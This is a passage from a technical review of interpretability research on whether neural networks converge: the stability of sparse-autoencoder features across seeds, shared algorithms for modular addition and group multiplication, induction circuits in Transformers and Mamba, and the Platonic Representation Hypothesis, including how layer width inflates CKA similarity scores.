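Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, with the same coefficients in each. The two dictionaries have equal losses over the whole circle, so only the seed determines which one an SAE learns. Every direction in one is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, a cosine of at most 0.5, and the matching test finds no shared features. Yet both SAEs have recovered the same plane and differ only in the directions they use to describe it.

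### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that much of the disagreement between real SAEs is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, and estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in a new run, meaning that the run would contain a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Relatively few latents fell in between.

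The unstable latents contributed much less. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted a random set of stable latents from the SAE's output and, separately, four times as many unstable ones to make up for their rarer firing. Deleting the stable latents did far more damage than deleting the unstable ones, which barely changed the quality of the reconstruction and made GPT-2's predictions only modestly worse when it ran on the result.

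Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, reached a compatible result with a different method. They measured each latent's energy (its mean squared activation) and its contribution to the total mismatch between SAEs trained with different seeds. In three small language models, the weakest latents, which together had about 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch, while the strongest, which had half the energy, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent.

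Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. Part of this overlap is expected by chance, because the unstable latents filled the equivalent of 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions of the activation space (compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents). Even a random subspace the size of the unstable one would capture about 60 per cent of the variance of any set of latents.

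A synthetic test gives cleaner evidence that a shared plane is enough to make latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As Gerasimov and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way.

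More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE on GPT-2 | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
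| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The first row may reflect how the penalty distinguishes between dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. The penalty is lower for the dictionary with less total activation, whereas TopK's loss is the same for both. However, the penalty also makes reconstruction worse. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates and starting a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

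Stability also helps distinguish trained networks from random ones, which scores for automatic descriptions of the latents can fail to do. When the same team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that the more crowded latents in Pythia-70M tended to be the stable ones. They measured a latent's crowding as its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A random stable latent was more crowded than a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. This fits less well with the shared-subspace account, which would suggest that crowded latents are the unstable ones, since latents packed into a smaller subspace should be crowded.

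The result could have been an artefact of the threshold. With four evenly spaced directions in a plane instead of three, every other direction in it lies within 45 degrees of one of them, so every latent would pass the 0.7 test whatever the seed. Lim and colleagues so checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the crowded latents had real counterparts. This rules out arbitrary axes as the explanation for most of the stable latents, but the unstable ones could still be different axes for a shared subspace.

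### Training SAEs to agree

If the training objective doesn't determine a single dictionary, an extra term might. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents that were still alive, meaning that their encoder and dictionary directions hadn't collapsed or diverged from each other, the share common to different seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. Steering also improved. Among latents with a valid description, adding a latent's direction to the activations shifted the generated text towards the expected concept in 13.0 per cent of trials, up from 6.3 per cent.

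The penalty also killed about 90 per cent of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the setting used for steering. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 latents, while 2 per cent of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

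Their starting figure is also very low. Lim and colleagues found that 64 per cent of latents were stable in the same model at about the same depth, with k = 64 and half as many latents. This test is looser because it compares only dictionary directions, but fewer than 10 per cent of Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised latents had a match under a similar test. Training length may explain some of the difference. In Lim and colleagues' runs, stable latents made up 15 per cent of those that were clearly stable or clearly unstable after 50 million tokens, and 76 per cent after a billion.

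Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar dependence on data in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. They compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of latents passed Paulo and Belrose's test. With 50 million, 29 per cent passed. An SAE can therefore score well on reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, long before its features become stable.

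### Similar directions can have different effects

Most of these studies match latents by direction, but each latent also has an activation pattern. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that a latent's direction and its activation pattern don't constrain each other, even in SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can point in the same direction but never fire on the same input, and latents with perpendicular directions can fire in exact proportion to each other.

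Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents do the same thing. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into a list of vectors. For each pair, Li subtracted the first latent's contribution from one layer, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in the output, an operation known as ablation. Li then did the same with the matched latent from another seed's SAE. The pair passed if

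Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖² ≤ 0.25

with both sums taken over a set of images that the SAEs had never seen. The share of matched pairs that passed was 12 per cent at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2, where the SAEs had half as many latents. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed. The SAEs at layer 6 used 552 of their 6,144 latents on an average token, which is hardly sparse, so the lowest figure may say more about those SAEs than about SAEs in general.

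Good matches by the usual standard often failed. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both the dictionary directions and the encoder rows, and 208 of them didn't pass. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. If one measures the same error at the edited layer, it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the two directions, ρ the cosine of their activations across inputs, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51, even for latents that fire on exactly the same inputs. This formula predicted the result at the output for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A threshold of 0.7 can establish that two latents are related, but it is too loose for anyone who wants to swap one for the other.

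Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. This made the replacement work for at most 11 of the weakly matched pairs in any setting. The plane example shows why a shared subspace may not help. Both dictionaries span the plane, but the first represents a point at 60 degrees as u₀ + u₁₂₀, so removing u₀ leaves a vector at 120 degrees. In the second, only u₆₀ is active, and removing part of it shortens the vector without changing its direction. No weighting of the second dictionary's latents therefore reproduces the edit.

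### Comparing different language models

Dictionary directions from different language models are in different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so they can't be compared by cosine similarity. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed comparing how the features are arranged relative to each other in each model. Their hypothesis, analogous feature universality, is that even if SAEs of different models learn different individual features, the feature spaces match after a transformation such as rotation.

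The researchers ran two models on the same text and paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. Typically about 20 per cent of the pairs survived. They then treated the surviving latents in each dictionary as a cloud of points and compared the two clouds.

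The best-known result compares middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Canonical correlation, computed after dropping low-variance directions, was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The correlation between feature distances in one model and those in the other was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings.

Both scores are far above chance. Canonical correlation allows stretching and shearing as well as rotation, so the second score is the better test of a match up to rotation, and 0.195 is weak. The evidence supports a linear correspondence between the selected features more than a shared geometry. The selection also favours agreement, because every remaining pair responds to some of the same words. Other researchers have used similar pairings to compare Transformers with Mamba, a design without attention.

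Later work avoids pairing by training one dictionary for several models at once. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one set of latents. The shared SAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for SAEs trained on a single model. When active latents were selected separately for each model, a given latent's activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of latents from separately trained SAEs matched afterwards.

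Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards latents that let one model's activations predict another's. A shared dictionary could also reconstruct each model's activations with latents reserved for that model, but Ognev and colleagues found that all four models used most latents about equally. So one set of latents can describe all four models with little loss of accuracy, even though separately trained SAEs don't find it. Much of the mismatch between those SAEs therefore comes from the choice of dictionary rather than from a difference between the models.

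*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a model the SAE was not trained on. Adapters translate each model's activations into a common space, where a single SAE with 32,768 latents represents each activation using 32 of them. On matched inputs, any two of the four training models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. OLMo, the model left out of SAE training, also shared about 24 with each of them.

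## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

On small mathematical tasks, separately trained networks usually learn variants of one algorithm. The random seed affects which variant a network learns, and changing the architecture can also change the steps of the calculation. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as convergence, mainly because they describe the algorithm at different levels of detail.

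Matching activations can't settle whether networks learned the same algorithm, so researchers choose tasks small enough that they can run the network on every possible input and compare its weights with a known mathematical solution.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Researchers train a network on part of the table of sums and test it on the rest. Often the network memorises the training sums first and gets the others right only much later, a pattern known as grokking.

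In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer did this with modulus 113. It gave each number a position on several circles. With modulus 7, the position of a on the circle of frequency k is

(cos(2πka/7), sin(2πka/7))

At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order. At frequency 2, each number is two sevenths of a turn from the one before, so the order round the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Adding b means rotating by b's angle. For example, at frequency 1, the number 5 is at 257 degrees and 4 is at 206. Their sum is 463 degrees, a full turn plus 103, which is the position of 2.

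The network scores each candidate answer c by how close it is to the rotated point, and adds up the scores from all its circles:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7), summed over the frequencies k in use

| Frequencies in use | Correct answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 | Lead over best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
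| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Frequencies 4 to 6 repeat the same circles in the opposite direction. One frequency is enough to get every sum right, but more frequencies give the correct answer a larger lead over the others. Frequencies 1 and 3 would do exactly as well as 1 and 2. The task favours no single frequency when the modulus is prime, because multiplying a, b and the answer by 2 keeps every correct sum correct and turns frequency 1 into frequency 2. Only the seed and the choice of training sums can make a network favour some frequencies over others.

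### One family of solutions

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this analysis to other groups. Their main example, S₅, consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must identify the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Rotations are easy to write as 2 × 2 matrices, and multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles. Every finite group has a short list of similar systems, in which multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ab. Mathematicians call the systems that don't break up into smaller ones irreducible representations, or irreps. (This sense of "representation" has nothing to do with a network's activations.) If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, the proposed algorithm is

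1. look up ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiply them to get ρ(ab);
3. score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal.

The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For two-dimensional rotations, the trace is twice the cosine of the remaining angle, so modular addition is a special case in which each frequency is an irreducible representation.

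In one network trained on S₅, the sign irrep and the four-dimensional "standard" irrep together accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. The sign records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Of the 128 neurons, 7 handled the sign, 119 handled the standard irrep, and 2 never fired. Removing the part of the activations that encoded the standard irrep of ab made the network perform worse than random guessing.

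Chughtai and colleagues then trained Transformers and simpler networks on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found that the same account fitted all of them. But the networks learned different irreps. Across 50 seeds on S₅, most learned the sign and standard irreps, some learned a second four-dimensional irrep or one of two five-dimensional ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The number of irreps also varied, and Transformers learned fewer than the simpler networks despite having more parameters.

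They distinguished strong universality, the hypothesis that all similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, the hypothesis that the models follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They concluded that their evidence supported the weak form and counted against the strong one.

### Matrices or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that a typical neuron tests where the combined rearrangement puts one object. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign, whose matrices are single numbers.

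Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 3 to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 1. Doing both moves object 3 to place 1 exactly when k = m. A neuron can test this by assigning the five places the numbers −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 and subtracting the number for k from the number for m, which gives zero if the places match. ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

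A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave object 1 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same further rearrangement gives a coset, such as the rearrangements that put object 3 in place 1. In 128 networks trained on S₅ (the rearrangements of five objects) and 100 trained on S₆ (the rearrangements of six), nearly every neuron's input was close to constant on each coset of some subgroup.

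The coset account also predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which preserves the size of negative results, would improve a trained network. When Stander and colleagues tried this, the average loss on S₅ fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They also showed why Chughtai and colleagues would have seen irreps even if the networks were using cosets. A function that is constant on cosets involves only certain irreps, and the number of cosets that two rearrangements share correlates with the trace.

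Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts. The matrices of an irrep can permute a finite set of vectors. For the rearrangements of four objects, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron. For S₅, it can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, each neuron compares one pair of vectors from the set after the two inputs have acted on them. They proved that a neuron's weights for one input fit this description exactly when the weights come from a single irrep and are constant on cosets, which are the conditions from the two earlier accounts.

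The size of the set also helps explain which irreps are common. The two four-dimensional irreps of S₅ need at least 5 and 10 vectors, so with one neuron per pair, their complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons. Ranking the irreps by the size of their smallest set gives the same order as ranking them by how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them. So the seed's choice isn't uniform, and irreps with cheaper circuits turn up more often. (Singular learning theory makes a related prediction, that Bayesian learning favours whichever of two equally accurate solutions has the lower learning coefficient.)

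Wu and colleagues tested how much of each network their account explains by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. A complete explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy, which was 100 per cent. The guarantee was near 100 per cent for about half of the 100 networks trained on S₅ and zero for most of the others, with an average of 50.4 per cent. The coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every network, though this may partly reflect how the team translated it into a program.

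Many of the failures had identifiable causes. Some networks lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity varied between pairs when it should have been constant, and these networks had higher loss and larger weights, as if training had stopped at a worse solution. All 100 networks had the neuron-level properties that the earlier papers described, so these properties are close to universal for this task and design, but the complete algorithm has been established for only about half of the networks.

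Some causal tests can prove little about which algorithm a network uses. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset paper's interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset algorithm, and got results in the same direction as the paper's.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that networks learn different algorithms for modular addition depending on their design. The researchers trained Transformers with modulus 59 and found that they used the circles in two ways. Below, x and y are the angles of the two inputs on one circle, and z is the angle of a candidate answer.

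The Clock algorithm is the one Nanda and colleagues described. It adds the angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This requires multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's, which attention can do.

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points, which needs no multiplication. Their midpoint is

cos((x − y)/2) · (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

and so lies on a line through the centre at half the required angle. The network then has to double this angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The algorithms give these scores:

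Clock: cos(x + y − z)

Pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z)

Because of the extra factor, the Pizza algorithm is less confident when the inputs are far apart on the circle and fails when they are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two sums. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close on another. Zhong and colleagues found that a Pizza network was 100 per cent accurate with six circles but 32.8 per cent accurate when restricted to one.

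This network had constant attention, so it weighted all tokens equally. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. They also measured how far the score for the correct answer depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The result was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for a standard Transformer.

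They then trained networks with attention between constant and standard. As attention moved towards standard, the algorithm the networks learned changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the change came closer to standard attention, perhaps because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

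The Clock and Pizza algorithms both require a network to arrange the numbers in circles, but most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained failed their test for circularity. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer Transformers passed, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The test was strict, so some networks that failed may have had nearly circular arrangements, but others had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The argument over Clock and Pizza therefore doesn't cover many of the networks that learned the task.

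### One algorithm, described more coarsely

Two later papers argue that Clock and Pizza are not really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the inputs to the ReLU layer, just after attention. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc of midpoints expected from the Pizza algorithm, with two directions explaining more than 99 per cent of the variance. A network using the Clock algorithm should instead have placed each pair of numbers on a circle according to their sum by this point.

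They explain this with a simple model of a neuron, in which the input to ReLU is

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that training sets for each neuron. If every neuron has φ = ψ, all the inputs lie on the disc. If the two shifts are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus in networks that receive the embeddings of a and b side by side instead of added together.

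This is good evidence against the Clock algorithm as originally described, at least at that layer. It doesn't show that the whole calculation is the same, because networks that start with the same disc can still process it differently. The gap between 0.17 and 0.85 in Zhong and colleagues' measurements suggests that the networks differ later in the calculation. The torus is also a different representation from the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that one can project it onto the disc, but no invertible linear map turns a four-dimensional shape into a two-dimensional one.

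McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more general description based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem says, for example, that a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number modulo 91. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer. Its neurons fire for answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies singles out the right one. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem because it works even when the modulus is prime and so has no smaller factors to use.

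They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. If a network with modulus n uses m frequencies picked at random, then with probability at least q the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough for n = 59, q = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, and 13 are enough for a modulus ten thousand times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, both in Clock and Pizza Transformers and in networks without attention.

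The proposal adds to the earlier results because the networks could have failed this test. Since the frequencies in its template are random, it is a precise version of weak universality and does not support the strong form. Some differences between architectures also remain. In networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron's input with separate waves in a and b and keep perfect accuracy, but the later layers of Transformers also needed waves in a + b.

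Two networks can follow the same template and still represent the numbers differently. Suppose one network with modulus 7 uses only frequency 1 and another uses only frequency 2. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the seven numbers, so CKA between the two networks' embeddings is exactly 0, as is every canonical correlation. Both networks place the numbers on a circle, but in a different order. A linear probe for "a is less than 4" works perfectly on frequency 1, where 0 to 3 occupy a single arc, but can't work on frequency 2, where 4, 5 and 6 lie among them. The abstract algorithm is enough to explain how the networks add, but reusing a probe requires knowing the frequencies.

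Trained networks tend to use several frequencies, so they overlap more than this. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which uses modulus 31, networks with different seeds had output scores that correlated at 0.446 and first hidden layers with a CKA of 0.57. Changing the learning rule gave about the same agreement as changing the seed.

In some designs, networks learn every possible frequency, so they can't differ in which ones they learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a two-layer network with modulus 23 and 512 neurons, each tuned to one frequency, that together cover all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports nearly equal use of every frequency in a network with 1,024 neurons and a group of 15 elements. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings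 reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, and they don't know why. So strong universality can hold for the frequencies in one design and fail in a slightly different one.

Even then, the shifts φ and ψ remain free. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if both are random for each neuron and the neuron's output weights have a shift of φ + ψ, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found the same relation between shifts in networks trained with several moduli, although their weights followed square waves instead of smooth ones. These networks share this relation, but their individual weights can vary between neurons and between seeds.

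### Induction in Transformers and Mamba

There is no complete list of the solutions a language model could learn, so comparisons of language models' algorithms are less exact. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M, which replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each token. Both models split text into tokens the same way and were trained on the same dataset.

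They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched all Mamba layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from another seed, and in new autoencoders for the original Pythia.

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
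|---|---|
| New autoencoders for the same model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features | below 0.196 |

Changing the architecture as well as the seed lowered the average by only 0.044, compared with 0.194 for retraining the autoencoders alone. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. For instance, a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one around layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

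The average describes simple features better than complex ones. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a particular word ending or punctuation mark. Features that another language model rated as more complex had weaker matches, even between two Pythia models trained from different seeds. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, in which case a middling correlation would underestimate their similarity. They couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture. Their method also lets many Pythia features match the same Mamba feature, so it would miss some differences in how finely the models divide a concept.

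For algorithms, they studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a document mentions "Professor Okafor" and later says "Professor", induction predicts "Okafor". In a Transformer, two attention heads can do this. An earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Okafor" also stores the information that "Professor" came before it. When "Professor" appears again, a later head attends to positions with that information and raises the probability of the token there.

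To find the corresponding steps in Mamba, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a text and on an altered copy with a different name. They then replaced selected activations in the original run with those from the altered run and measured how far the score of the correct name fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score by far the most. The crucial information entered this state one token after the name, where a short convolution (a weighted combination of a token and the three before it) had combined "Professor" and "Okafor".

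Both models therefore store each token with the one before it and look up the pair later. They do this with different components, and Mamba stores the pair one position later than the Transformer does, even though its convolution could have combined the two words at the name itself. An early look at a second task showed the same delay, and Wang and colleagues don't know why. They call the two induction algorithms the same, which is fair at this level of description. But they compared the circuits by hand, without a numerical score, so nobody can say whether the induction circuits are more or less alike than the features.

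### Circuits across seeds and scales

The modular-addition circuit also appears inside a larger task. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic that combines assigning values with adding them. One of the model's neurons almost perfectly matched the wave predicted for frequency 11, though one neuron is slim evidence about the rest of the circuit. A second training run showed the same sudden changes in accuracy as the first, but at different times.

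Describing each neuron by a single frequency is more accurate for wide networks than for narrow ones. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrow networks often mix a second frequency with their main one, and that this becomes rarer as the layer gets wider.

Induction is the best-established case in language models. Olsson and colleagues described the two-head circuit in 2022, and researchers have since found it in many Transformers. Wang and colleagues repeated their feature comparison on models with 2.8 billion parameters and reached the same conclusion as for the small models. We can't infer which heads perform induction in either of two models just from finding that both do it, because heads can change roles even within one training run, as the verb-agreement heads do in Pythia.

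## Do larger and better models become more alike?

Larger and better models do become more alike in one limited sense. As language models improve, the items that are nearest neighbours in their representations increasingly match those in image models, at least under the standard measure. The match is small in absolute terms and doesn't extend to exact distances. Researchers still dispute whether the overall arrangement of the items also becomes more alike. Most of the evidence comes from comparing models trained on different data, so it is only indirect evidence about networks trained on the same data.

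### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even data as different as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that scale drives this convergence. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the reality that produces them.

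The first experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image models. For each of 1,000 photographs, it measured how much the models agreed on which other photographs were most similar. It also tested each model on 19 classification tasks. Models that solved more of the tasks had representations more similar to each other than weaker models did.

The better-known experiment compares image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, Huh and colleagues found the ten pictures nearest to it in the image model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. They then calculated the share of those ten pictures whose captions were among those ten captions. The mKNN score, with k = 10, is the average of this share over all the pictures. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the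 other and kept the highest score.

The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which is about 16 times chance but still means that more than eight in ten neighbours differed between the two models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Some of the mismatch comes from captions that omit most of what is in the picture, since longer captions gave higher scores.

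The answer depends heavily on the choice of similarity score. Huh and colleagues report in an appendix that their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. Their case for convergence therefore depended from the start on a score that measures shared neighbours.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why scale might make models more alike. First, each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten. Second, larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size, which would keep large models from diverging despite their extra capacity.

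The argument from capacity rests on the assumption that there is a single best representation. Modular addition is a small counterexample, because networks can add perfectly with different sets of frequencies. Huh and colleagues would answer that they expect many solutions for one narrow task, and they limit their claim to systems that have to do well on many tasks.

They also offer a mathematical argument for what the shared representation might be. Imagine a world made of discrete events, and a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. For this kind of training, called contrastive learning, the best possible representation f satisfies

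f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information. If snow and skis occur together eight times as often as they would by coincidence, it is log 8, or about 2.1.

Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. Pictures then occur together with the same probabilities as the sentences that describe them. An image model and a language model trained in this way would have the same table of inner products, apart from the constant, so their representations, once centred, would differ only by a rotation.

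Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a photograph. They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how alike the models can become. As evidence that co-occurrence matters in practice, they arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in small photographs, and colour words by their distances in language models. Both layouts roughly matched how people perceive the colours.

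### Wide layers look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two features of larger models, including the width of their layers, raise similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common.

To see why, fill two matrices X and Y with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1. Each has n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per unit. The numerator of CKA is ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of d² squared entries. Each entry is a sum of n random products. Such a sum is zero on average, but its square is n on average, so the numerator is about nd². In the denominator, XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n, whose squares add up to n²d, and about d² other entries, whose squares add up to about nd². YᵀY is the same. Therefore

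CKA ≈ nd² / (n²d + nd²) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

When a layer has as many units as there are inputs, two unrelated representations have a CKA of about 0.5. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 units, their CKA is 0.8. Real activations vary in far fewer independent directions than there are units, so the CKA between unrelated representations is lower in real networks, but it still tends to rise with width.

Width inflates the scores of related models too. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. If the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured CKA rises towards 1.

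The chance level of mKNN doesn't depend on width. If two representations are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in the first has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the second, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here.

### The best of many layers

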